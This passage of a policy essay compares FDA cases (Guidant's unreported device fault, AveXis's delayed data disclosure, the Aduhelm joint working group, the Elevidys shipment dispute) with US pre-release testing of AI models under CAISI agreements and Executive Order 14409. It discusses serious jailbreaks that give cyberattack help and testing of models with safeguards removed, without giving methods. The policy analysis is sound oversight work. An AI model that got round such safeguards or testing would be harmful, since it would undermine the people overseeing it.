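The panel attributed much of Guidant's silence to its internal rules. One rule was to alert doctors when a device performed worse than the company had predicted. In June 2005 the Prizm was still failing less often than Guidant's target, so the rule did not require an alert. An otherwise reliable device can easily meet such a target even if it has a fault that kills a few patients.

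News of the fault also travelled slowly inside the company. The engineers who assessed failures decided whether to raise them with others, and at times only one of the three posts for defibrillators was filled. Many employees received a regular summary of recurring faults, known as the Red Book, but it was unclear what they should do with it. The panel thought its wide circulation may have reassured people, since many colleagues had the same information and nobody seemed worried. Guidant's top management committee had not heard about the faults.

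### The penalty

Prosecutors charged Guidant on 25 February 2010, and on 5 April it pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, one for the false report of August 2003 and one for failing to report the March 2005 correction. Judge Donovan Frank rejected the plea agreement on 27 April, partly because it didn't include probation. On 12 January 2011 he sentenced the company to three years' probation, a fine of $253,962,251 and a forfeiture of $42,079,675, about $296 million in total, according to the Department of Justice's *US v. Guidant LLC*.

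Boston Scientific, which had bought Guidant in 2006, later paid $30 million to settle a civil case about devices implanted in Medicare patients. The Department of Justice's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million* gives earlier dates for when Guidant knew of the faults, April 2002 for the Prizm and November 2003 for the Renewal, but no court has tested these allegations.

Guidant's convictions covered what it told, or failed to tell, the FDA, but not its silence towards doctors. Judge Frank also found no evidence that the two offences had directly harmed anyone. The change that Guidant misdescribed in 2003 had made the Prizm safer, and the 2005 update had reached the doctors who needed it.

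This ruling concerned who could claim compensation. It didn't settle whether an honest report would have prevented deaths, though it might have. Ulatowski said that when the FDA finds a design problem in one product, it always asks whether other products share it. That is how its review of the Prizm in 2005 led it to the Renewal. If Guidant had described the Prizm's repair accurately in August 2003, the FDA could have asked the same question almost a year before the patient in Spain died. That would have given Guidant's engineers a reason to look for the Renewal's fault, although we can't know whether they would have found it by then.

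The sentence came more than seven years after the false report, but Guidant's customers reacted much faster. Its US sales of pacemakers and defibrillators fell 29%, from $469.0 million in the third quarter of 2004 to $331.2 million in the same quarter of 2005. An earlier recall would also have reduced sales, but it would probably have damaged doctors' trust less.

### AveXis and the manipulated data

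Zolgensma is a gene therapy for young children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle control and is a leading genetic cause of infant death. AveXis, a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Novartis, developed it.

AveXis appears to have learned by 14 March 2019 that its application to the FDA for Zolgensma contained manipulated data. The FDA approved the drug on 24 May without knowing this. AveXis told the agency on 28 June, 106 days after 14 March and 35 days after the approval. The device deadlines did not apply, since Zolgensma is not a device.

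The data came from an animal test that AveXis had used to measure the product's potency. The company had stopped using the test in June 2018, as it told patients' families in a letter (AveXis, 2019). Data from the human trials showed no sign of manipulation.

The public learned of the problem on 6 August 2019 from the FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics centre, said the concerns involved only a small portion of the test data and that the drug should stay on the market. Ned Sharpless, the acting head of the FDA, warned that the agency would, if appropriate, use its full powers, which could include civil or criminal penalties.

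Novartis (2019) replied the same day, saying that AveXis had disclosed the problem voluntarily. Its chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, said the company had wanted to finish its own investigation first so that it could give the FDA a proper technical analysis.

This defence has some merit, because an accusation of manipulated data may be mistaken, and reporting it unchecked could ruin an employee's reputation for nothing. But AveXis was investigating while the FDA was deciding whether to approve the drug. If AveXis had sent the FDA a short note in March saying it was investigating doubts about one animal test, the FDA could have chosen whether to wait.

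An internal FDA memo found that earlier notice could have delayed Zolgensma's approval, Science & Enterprise reported. The FDA still considered the drug safe and effective after its review, so a delay could have harmed children who needed treatment quickly, and AveXis's silence may have helped some of them. But AveXis could not have known in March what the FDA would conclude in August, so this possible benefit would be a poor basis for a reporting policy.

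The matter closed in 2020 without a fine or prosecution. The FDA classed its inspection findings as problems the company could correct voluntarily. By then, Novartis had promised to report any credible allegation about the data in a pending application to the FDA within five business days.

### Why companies wait

Both companies waited for more certainty than the FDA needed. AveXis is the clearer case because it investigated first and reported afterwards. Guidant had found the cause of the Prizm's fault and changed the design by November 2002, but it said nothing because it still lacked evidence that the fault was common enough to matter by its own standards.

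Companies are tempted to wait because a false alarm loses them sales and invites lawsuits immediately, while most of the harm from a late report falls on patients. An investigation also has no natural end. Engineers who find out why a device failed will want to know how many others might fail, and then whether the repair works. Each question is reasonable, and answering them all can take years.

Even before a company is sure of its findings, a regulator can compare its incomplete report with others, ask about similar products or postpone a decision due next week. Novartis's promise is therefore a better rule than the one AveXis followed, because the reporting deadline is counted from a credible allegation, when the investigation may have barely begun.

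### Would early reports bury the regulator?

The usual objection is that companies would send the FDA so many weak warnings that its staff would miss the serious ones. When the Guidant panel wrote in 2006, the FDA was already receiving about 180,000 medical device reports a year, or around 700 every working day. Most described minor problems or problems not caused by a malfunction.

Guidant's case gives the objection some support. In February 2005, a month before Oukrop died, the company sent the FDA a long annual report showing that some of its devices were short-circuiting, according to *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005). The FDA aims to review such reports within 90 days, but it is unclear when anyone read this one or what they concluded from it. The agency kept the data confidential and issued its safety alert in June.

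So the FDA had received some of the evidence but didn't act on it in time. More reports of the same kind would probably not have helped. A one-page letter saying that Guidant had found a potentially fatal fault, knew the cause and was still selling unrepaired devices would have been much harder to overlook.

The panel proposed a test that could separate such letters from the rest. It wanted a single failure to go to senior reviewers, inside and outside Guidant, if it met three conditions:

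- it involved a risk of death or serious injury
- the company knew or suspected the cause
- the same thing was likely to happen to other patients

The panel meant this test for deciding when to warn doctors, but it would work just as well for deciding when to report urgently to a regulator. The Prizm's fault met all three conditions by November 2002, when Guidant had recorded only a few failures. The panel considered also requiring a minimum number of failures but rejected the idea, because the right number depends on what harm the fault can do.

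A similar test would suit frontier labs. Users find jailbreaks all the time, and a lab that reported every one would create the same glut of reports that the FDA has. Far fewer jailbreaks give users serious help with a cyberattack, work for other people, and have a cause the lab can at least guess at. The lab's liaison could report one of these the same day in a few lines, stating what the lab has seen, which models the jailbreak affects, what the lab doesn't yet know and when it will write again. Some state laws now require reports of certain AI incidents within hours or days.

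Labs should also report repairs, because a company that changes its product to remove a danger has already decided that the danger is real. A lab that fixes a serious jailbreak and tells the government only that it has "improved robustness" is doing roughly what Guidant did in August 2003.

Early reports may be harder to get from labs than from device makers. The rule that a report is not an admission of fault protects a device maker to some extent, but a lab's main worry is probably that officials will take its model offline, as they did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Confidentiality terms can't remove that worry, but they could at least commit the government to hearing the lab's account before it acts, except in an emergency.

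The government's liaison would also need a deadline. If a lab has a day to report a dangerous jailbreak, an official should have to confirm within hours that someone qualified has read the report.

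## Contact too close and contact broken, in the cases of Aduhelm and Elevidys

Guidant and AveXis told the FDA too little. Biogen, an American biotechnology company, by contrast, was in touch with the agency at least 115 times in a year about its Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm. The full number is unknown because the FDA's records were incomplete. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, although none of its outside advisers had recommended approval.

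Four years later the FDA had the opposite problem with Sarepta, the maker of the gene therapy Elevidys. Sarepta reported a patient's death to the agency, but when the FDA asked it to stop shipping the therapy, the two argued through press releases.

### Aduhelm and the joint working group

Aduhelm clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen began two phase 3 trials in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee calculated that they would probably fail. The fullest account of what followed is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report from the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees based on an 18-month staff investigation.

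Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, met the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, Billy Dunn, at a conference in Philadelphia. Sandrock described findings from the trials, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place on 14 June 2019. The results were hard to interpret because one trial looked successful and the other didn't, so the FDA proposed that its staff and Biogen's analyse them together in a "working group". The group planned to meet several times a week. Biogen completed its application in July 2020.

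The committees' headline figure is "at least 115" contacts over those 12 months, though the parts they list add up to 118:

- 45 group meetings with both Dunn and Samantha Budd Haeberlein, who led clinical development at Biogen
- 7 group meetings without them
- 66 other calls and substantive email exchanges between members of the group

For the 66 calls and exchanges, the committees found scheduling emails but no official record. The group's own meetings were only somewhat better documented. An FDA reviewer said Biogen kept the records and emailed them to the agency, although the FDA normally takes the minutes. FDA staff had not filed all of them when they approved the drug. The agency's files showed just 13 meetings with Biogen, according to *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals* (Becker's Hospital Review).

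The group also lost its sceptics. In September 2019 an FDA statistician told colleagues that Biogen's evidence did not meet the standard for effectiveness. The statisticians had taken part in the group until then, but it stopped inviting them around October. They still raised their doubts in formal meetings, but they no longer had a say in how the group analysed the data.

### The briefing document and the vote

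Before the FDA decides on a difficult drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. The company and the FDA usually each write a briefing document for the experts, who can compare the company's case with the reviewers' opinion of it. For Aduhelm, Biogen and the FDA wrote one document together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs on which its staff broadly agreed.

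This time they didn't agree. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after their colleagues had started writing it with Biogen. Biogen could read the FDA's replies to its arguments in advance. On 9 October 2020 the FDA asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the agency had drafted for its own section into the company's section. An adviser reading the final version could not have known that the FDA had written part of Biogen's argument.

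The joint document did not win over the advisers. When they met on 6 November 2020, none of the 11 recommended approval. Several complained that the agency and the company seemed too friendly, according to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*.

In April 2021 a council of senior FDA staff also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. This route allows a drug onto the market if it changes a biological marker, in this case amyloid, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit. The FDA had never put this option to its advisers. It approved Aduhelm on 7 June, and three of the advisers resigned within weeks. One called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

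### Was the FDA too close to Biogen?

The FDA defends close work with a company as normal, and often desirable, when a disease is serious and has few treatments. Its internal review, finished a week before the approval, found that the contact with Biogen "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate and consistent with policy. Dunn had thought the better of the two trials might be "a home run". Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's acting head, called the evidence "very, very solid" and attributed the controversy to "process problems", according to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To 'Process Problems'*.

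The general point is right, since millions of people have Alzheimer's and an agency that refused to help a company understand confusing results could delay a useful drug by years. But the committees pointed out that the FDA agreed to the joint group before anyone had done the analyses that might have shown whether Aduhelm deserved this much effort. The internal review also conceded that a joint briefing document was the wrong choice when FDA staff disagreed so strongly.

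Critics of such arrangements worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. The health department's inspector general found no malfeasance, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025), but the Aduhelm case suggests that capture can happen through a more ordinary process than the bribes or promises of a job people often associate with it. Officials who spend a year on an analysis with a company may start to regard it as their own work and see colleagues who doubt it as obstacles.

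We can't be sure this is what happened. Dunn was hopeful about the drug early on and might have supported it even if the group had never met.

Better records would probably not have changed the decision either, since senior officials knew about the statisticians' doubts when they made it. Records would have helped outsiders check what happened, but the drug's reviewers also needed some distance from Biogen. A government institute that tests AI models could have the same problem if its staff spend months working on evaluations with a lab's safety team. Someone who took no part in the joint work should write the final assessment, or at least be able to attach a dissent.

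### What the FDA changed

The committees recommended in December 2022 that the FDA record all substantive contact with companies and adopt a protocol for joint briefing documents. An FDA plan from July 2021 already included regular training in how to document contacts, along with guidelines on joint documents and on scientific disagreements among staff. The agency was still working on these changes in August 2022.

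The inspector general then checked whether other drugs had similar problems. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 accelerated approvals and found concerns about three, including Aduhelm and an older Sarepta drug. The inspectors had picked ten of the 24 because people they interviewed considered them troubling, so the proportion among all accelerated approvals is probably lower than one in eight, and Aduhelm seems to have been unusual.

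The FDA accepted the inspector general's recommendation to document its meetings with companies properly, and HHS OIG marked it as implemented on 18 May 2026, almost five years after the approval. The FDA rejected a second recommendation, to define which applications must go to a council that oversees accelerated approvals. It therefore still has no fixed rule for when a team that has worked closely with a company must get a second opinion.

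Biogen gained little from the approval. It had estimated that Aduhelm could bring in as much as $18 billion a year, but earned $3 million from the drug in 2021. Several large hospitals declined to offer it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Aduhelm is now off the market. The weak evidence and the initial price of $56,000 a year would have put off many buyers anyway, but doctors also had less reason to trust an approval that the company had helped to prepare.

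### Elevidys and the deaths

Elevidys is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles. It is given as a single infusion and uses a modified virus to carry a replacement gene into the body. By the summer of 2024 the FDA had given it ordinary approval for patients who can walk and accelerated approval for those who can't.

Two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta disclosed the first death in March 2025 and the second in June, when it also stopped shipping the therapy for patients who can't walk. The FDA issued a public notice about both deaths on 24 June, according to CGTLive (2025).

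The third patient to die was a 51-year-old man in an early trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, that used the same type of virus as Elevidys. He had never taken Elevidys. Sarepta (2025) said it told the FDA on 20 June that his liver failure was life-threatening, and on 3 July that he had died. It also informed doctors and the leaders of patient groups. The wider public had learned of his death from news reports by 18 July.

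### Ten days in July 2025

On Friday 18 July, news outlets reported that the FDA would ask Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta said it learned of the plan from these reports, at the same time as its patients. The FDA made the request shortly after 2:30 p.m., and Sarepta refused.

The FDA announced the refusal the same day. It also halted Sarepta's limb-girdle trials and revoked a special status it had given the company's virus technology. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency "takes swift action when patient safety is at risk". At 7:39 that evening Sarepta published its own statement, arguing that there was no new sign of danger to patients who can walk.

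On Saturday Sarepta wrote to families that it would keep shipping Elevidys to these patients, and that the choice of treatment should remain with them and their doctors.

On the evening of Monday, 21 July, Sarepta gave in and told families it would pause all US shipments from the end of the next day, so that it could answer the FDA's questions while the two revised the label. It also cited the need for a good working relationship with the agency, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*.

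On Friday 25 July the FDA announced that it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. By Monday the 28th it had concluded that the treatment did not cause his death, and it recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who can walk. The pause had lasted six days. Shipments for patients who can't walk stayed on hold, as AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) noted.

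### What power the FDA had

The FDA cited no legal power when it announced its request to stop shipments, and Sarepta called the request "informal". The request was not legally binding, unlike the US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

The FDA did have binding powers over Sarepta, and it used one that same Friday to halt the limb-girdle trials. It can also suspend a gene therapy's licence if it finds a danger to health, but the company can contest the decision. A 2022 law lets the FDA withdraw accelerated approvals more quickly. This would not have helped much here, because Sarepta had already stopped shipping to the patients whom the accelerated approval covered. The dispute was over patients who can walk, for whom Elevidys had ordinary approval.

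The request still put pressure on Sarepta, which needed the FDA to approve a new label, lift the hold on its trials and review its future products. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies had worried that the agency might take Elevidys off the market even for patients who can walk, according to Awesome Capital (2025). A company in this position probably can't refuse a voluntary request for long. Sarepta held out for three days and later said it had made the pause "at the suggestion of FDA".

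### Why the request became a public quarrel

Both sides had a reasonable case, and specialists could have disagreed about it for weeks. The FDA knew of three deaths from liver failure after treatments that used the same type of virus. Elevidys is also given as a single infusion, so patients cannot stop taking it if the danger turns out to be real. Sarepta replied that the man in the trial had received a different product, made by a different process and given at a different dose, and that both boys had belonged to a group it no longer supplied.

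The FDA and Sarepta had some time to discuss it. By Sarepta's account, the FDA had known of the man's death for 15 days when it asked for an immediate halt. But the FDA's formal meetings were too slow for this dispute, and its appeals procedure doesn't cover informal requests. So Sarepta could only agree or refuse, a few hours after reading about the request in the news.

The two sides also had not agreed on terms for a temporary halt, such as how long it would last, what evidence would end it and who would announce it. Sarepta might have accepted a six-day pause on the Friday if the FDA had offered one. But it had reason to fear a much longer one, because investors thought the FDA might demand another safety study before shipments could resume.

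After the request leaked, the FDA and Sarepta were also addressing patients and investors, and it is harder to take back a refusal after announcing it in a press release. A phone call on the Thursday might have prevented the quarrel.

### What the quarrel cost

Families suffered first, including some who already had a date for treatment. On the first day, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, a patient group, asked both sides for clarity. It later called the events "unsettling" in its *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025).

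Sarepta lost credibility by telling families on Saturday that it would keep shipping and on Monday that it would not. The FDA showed other companies that they could refuse its requests, then withdrew this one a business day after announcing a new investigation. The FDA's quick review was good for patients, but companies may now wonder how much evidence supports its next urgent request.

The final decision was close to what both sides had already accepted on 18 July. On 14 November 2025 the FDA approved a new label that limits Elevidys to patients who can walk and carries the agency's most prominent warning, about fatal liver injury. It also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year. The FDA had said on 18 July that only patients who can walk should receive the drug, and Sarepta was already shipping only to them. Sarepta had also agreed to the warning in July, according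 to PPMD's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025). The public fight was about whether to briefly pause shipments during the review.

Sarepta has not recovered. In the two years to July 2026, it lost most of its market value, and sales of Elevidys were falling as competitors appeared, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026). Its longtime chief executive, Doug Ingram, announced his retirement in February, and Michael Severino replaced him on 28 July. The deaths and the narrower label probably explain more of this decline than the ten days in July do.

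### Keeping contact both close and recorded

Banning informal contact between officials and companies in response to Aduhelm could make a dispute like the one over Elevidys more likely, because officials and executives who speak only in scheduled meetings have no quick way to sort out a disagreement. The 66 Aduhelm calls and email exchanges were a problem because nobody wrote them up and the people who might have objected were not involved. A lab and a government can therefore talk as often as they need to, as long as someone files a short note the same day and the officials who judge the model did not help the lab test it.

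Sarepta reported the man's death promptly, while Guidant and AveXis at first did not report the problems they had found. But prompt reporting doesn't settle what should happen next. A lab and a government that disagree about a newly found jailbreak will also have incomplete evidence and very little time. They could agree in advance that officials may ask for a halt of, say, three days if they give their reasons in writing, and that neither side will announce the halt before the two have talked. A lab would find this easier to accept than an open-ended request, and officials would have to decide within three days whether they had grounds for an order.

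## Pre-release access in the United States under the CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409

Officials who worry about a new AI model may know it only from the lab's description, unless the lab has let them use it before release. By contrast, the FDA had already reviewed and approved Elevidys when it asked Sarepta to stop shipping the therapy. US labs give pre-release access under two arrangements. The older is a set of agreements with CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department. The newer is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which gives the central decision to the director of the NSA.

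### What the CAISI agreements cover

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced those three deals, outlines the arrangement. A lab lets CAISI use a model before the public can, and CAISI may continue to test it after release. Labs frequently provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks the public version to write an attack program, it may refuse. That refusal is evidence that the safeguard works, but it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around it.

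Evaluators from other agencies can test models alongside CAISI's staff, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A lab can reach several agencies through one contact, but people from agencies it has never dealt with may also get access to its model, so the confidentiality terms need to cover them too.

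What the lab gets back is less clear. NIST mentions information-sharing and voluntary improvements to products, so presumably the testers tell the lab what they found and the lab decides what to fix. The announcement gives no deadline or format for this feedback. Timing matters because a lab that hears about a weakness a week after launch would have to fix it while people are using the model.

CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations seems to include assessments after release and other research, as well as tests before release. It therefore doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before release, or how often it saw one early enough to affect a launch.

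### CAISI stops publishing its results

CAISI was not the only agency considered for testing AI models. In late April 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the risks of advanced models. The office was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department announced CAISI's three new agreements the day after that report. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails.

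A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

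The pause seems to have lasted. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his letter. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, still described CAISI as having stopped publishing research.

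On 24 November, CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what its user could do without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). So CAISI can apparently still publish some of its methods, even if it can't publish its results.

As in the FDA's meetings, privacy may let a lab speak more freely, because its rivals won't read about its weaknesses. But this argument doesn't apply to everything CAISI used to publish. Budd's main example was CAISI's research on security flaws in open models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Those reports helped American businesses decide which models to avoid, and withholding them doesn't protect any American lab's secrets.

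### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to set up a new review. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

Clause (a) requires a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's skill at advanced cyber tasks. The agencies also set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes this decision after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of the cybersecurity agency and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

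The NSA probably knows more than any other US agency about how skilled attackers work, which is a good reason to involve it. But it also has a professional interest in the flaws that a new model could find, and the order has its director decide which models the government should see first.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon, but mediocre at hacking, would fall outside the definition. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

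Clause (b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three parts:

- A lab can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
- A lab can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against theft by insiders.
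- The lab and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The first part resembles the FDA's pre-IND meeting, because a lab can learn early what officials will expect. For the third part, the order doesn't specify who decides if a lab wants to include a foreign bank and an official objects.

Clause (c), the bar on mandatory licensing, protects labs less than it seems to, because it limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The export controls on Anthropic's two models therefore didn't contradict the order's text. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, thought the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

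### Thirty days before what?

Under Executive Order 14409, the 30 days end when the lab gives the model to trusted partners, which may be weeks before its public release. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as ending at public release. For example, Forlini (2026) wrote in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that labs have up to 30 days to submit models before their public release.

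Suppose a lab plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 31 March and to everyone else on 30 April. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 March. If the access period ended at the public release instead, the government would get the model on 31 March, the same day as the banks and utilities.

The difference matters most if the testers find something serious. On the order's timetable, they can tell the lab while only the lab and the government have the model. On the other timetable, the lab might have to withdraw the model from dozens of organisations, some of which may already have built it into their security work. The word "other" also suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner.

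The order doesn't cover labs that have no partner stage, for which the 30 days would presumably run to the public release. The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a lab that offered the government five days would still comply with the wording. Officials who need the full month have to persuade the lab to grant it.

With the same partner release on 31 March, the 90-day period in the rejected May draft would have started on 31 December, and the 14-day period that some in industry wanted would have started on 17 March. Three months before launch, a lab may still be training the model, so testers could spend weeks on a version that differs from the one people eventually use. If the lab instead waits until the model is finished before starting a 90-day period, it has to delay the release of a finished product by three months.

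*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the delay and the softer wording support a common view that technology executives can hold up White House policy. That may be so, given David Sacks's phone call on the morning of the planned signing. But 30 days of access to a nearly finished model is still more than twice what some companies had asked for, and it seems a reasonable compromise.

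### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, but labs kept finishing models in the meantime. On 26 June OpenAI announced that the administration would initially decide who could use its most powerful model, GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which draws on a Politico report, adds that officials had pressed OpenAI to restrict the model to a small group of partners that the administration approved. The article does not name the officials or agency responsible for the approvals.

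This was stricter than the arrangement in the order, under which the lab and the government choose partners together. It's unclear how the approvals worked. OpenAI may have proposed a list from which officials removed a few names, which would have left the company in control of most of its launch. Or officials may have picked the customers themselves, in which case they would have been deciding which American companies got a commercial advantage.

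Forlini reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July after working closely with the government. The restricted stage had lasted 13 days, which is short by the standards of drug regulation, but OpenAI's customers could not have known on 26 June how long it would last.

Companies complained more about the uncertainty than about the review itself. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, saw a "real need for a formal process" instead of one-off decisions. Industry representatives also told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers because they feared it would respond with export controls. That fear will probably also make companies hesitate to report problems.

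Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, went further and said the government had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". This looks exaggerated in hindsight, since GPT-5.6 came out less than two weeks later. On 21 July Google said that it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. Khan was more convincing when he said that officials had dismissed the risks for too long, and so had not prepared for such decisions or hired the experts to make them.

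### The framework of August 2026

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. The administration had shown a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all commented on it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Smaller companies also attended, but a source cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

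The administration decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about its contents from people who attended the briefings or heard about them, and Nolan gives the fullest account.

The framework reportedly covers a model if it is closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined the other two conditions. The order defines a covered frontier model by its score on a classified test, so a lab might need to ask the NSA whether its model is covered.

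Labs can submit a model for up to 30 days, and officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the results more useful, because testers examine roughly the model that people will use. But it also leaves the lab little time to fix any problems they find, since further training may take longer than the days remaining. An earlier, shorter look at an unfinished version could help, much as the FDA sees a drug company's plan before the large trials start.

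Officials from different parts of the administration will run the review, and no single agency will be in charge. This is probably the weakest part of the design, because a lab that disagrees with a finding has to work out whom to argue with, and the officials may give it different answers. Naming one person to collect the officials' questions and send the lab their reply would solve much of the problem without taking power from any agency.

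The government is to hold submitted models in high-security environments and log access to them in detail. These logs would help if a model leaked and the government and the lab suspected each other. The framework also reportedly includes a rule that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan interprets "employees" as the lab's own staff. If she is right, the rule is a significant demand, because labs use unreleased models for their own research and programming, and many earlier proposals for AI rules did not restrict such use.

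### Open models

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This seems odd at first, because testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. A lab can restrict a closed model if a flaw turns up after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

One practical explanation is that the open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to submit them to the NSA for voluntary review. CAISI can still test these models once they are public, as it did with DeepSeek's.

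American developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a month's delay, which helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has looked at, even if the government didn't mean to recommend them. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

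### Should the rules be secret?

The administration has offered little public defence of its decision to keep the framework private. The White House official told Axios that the government needn't share a document with everyone merely because it is unclassified, which is true but doesn't explain why this one should be withheld.

A better case can be made for keeping the benchmark secret. If the NSA published its tests and threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn what American officials can measure and what they fear. Labs also need to know that testers won't reveal details of unreleased products.

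These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. Publishing how a lab submits a model, how soon officials reply and what happens when they disagree would barely help an attacker. The FDA publishes its meeting timetable down to the day and still keeps trial data confidential. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework.

The critics mostly accept this distinction. On 9 September, a group of 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they concede that he may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They wanted the framework's standards, structure and operational details, partly because Congress was working on its own rules. *Left-right coalition seeks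 release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued the administration earlier that month to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that rules can only restrain companies if people outside them know the rules (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). He compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation. His argument seems right for violations an outsider could observe, such as a launch without the promised notice. It applies less to the test results, which an outsider couldn't check without the model.

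Another complaint is that secrecy favours the largest labs (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft framework, so they know what officials want and can plan their launches around it. A smaller company building its first very capable closed model may not learn what officials want until it asks. Few companies are in that position, so the harm today is probably modest, but it would fall on the companies that might compete with the largest labs.

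The large labs' early role is less worrying in itself, because officials who design a testing process need to know how labs build and release models. The FDA also negotiates its deadlines with industry, but patient groups and Congress have a say in those deadlines too. Nobody outside the AI framework has a similar chance to spot a term that suits the labs better than the public.

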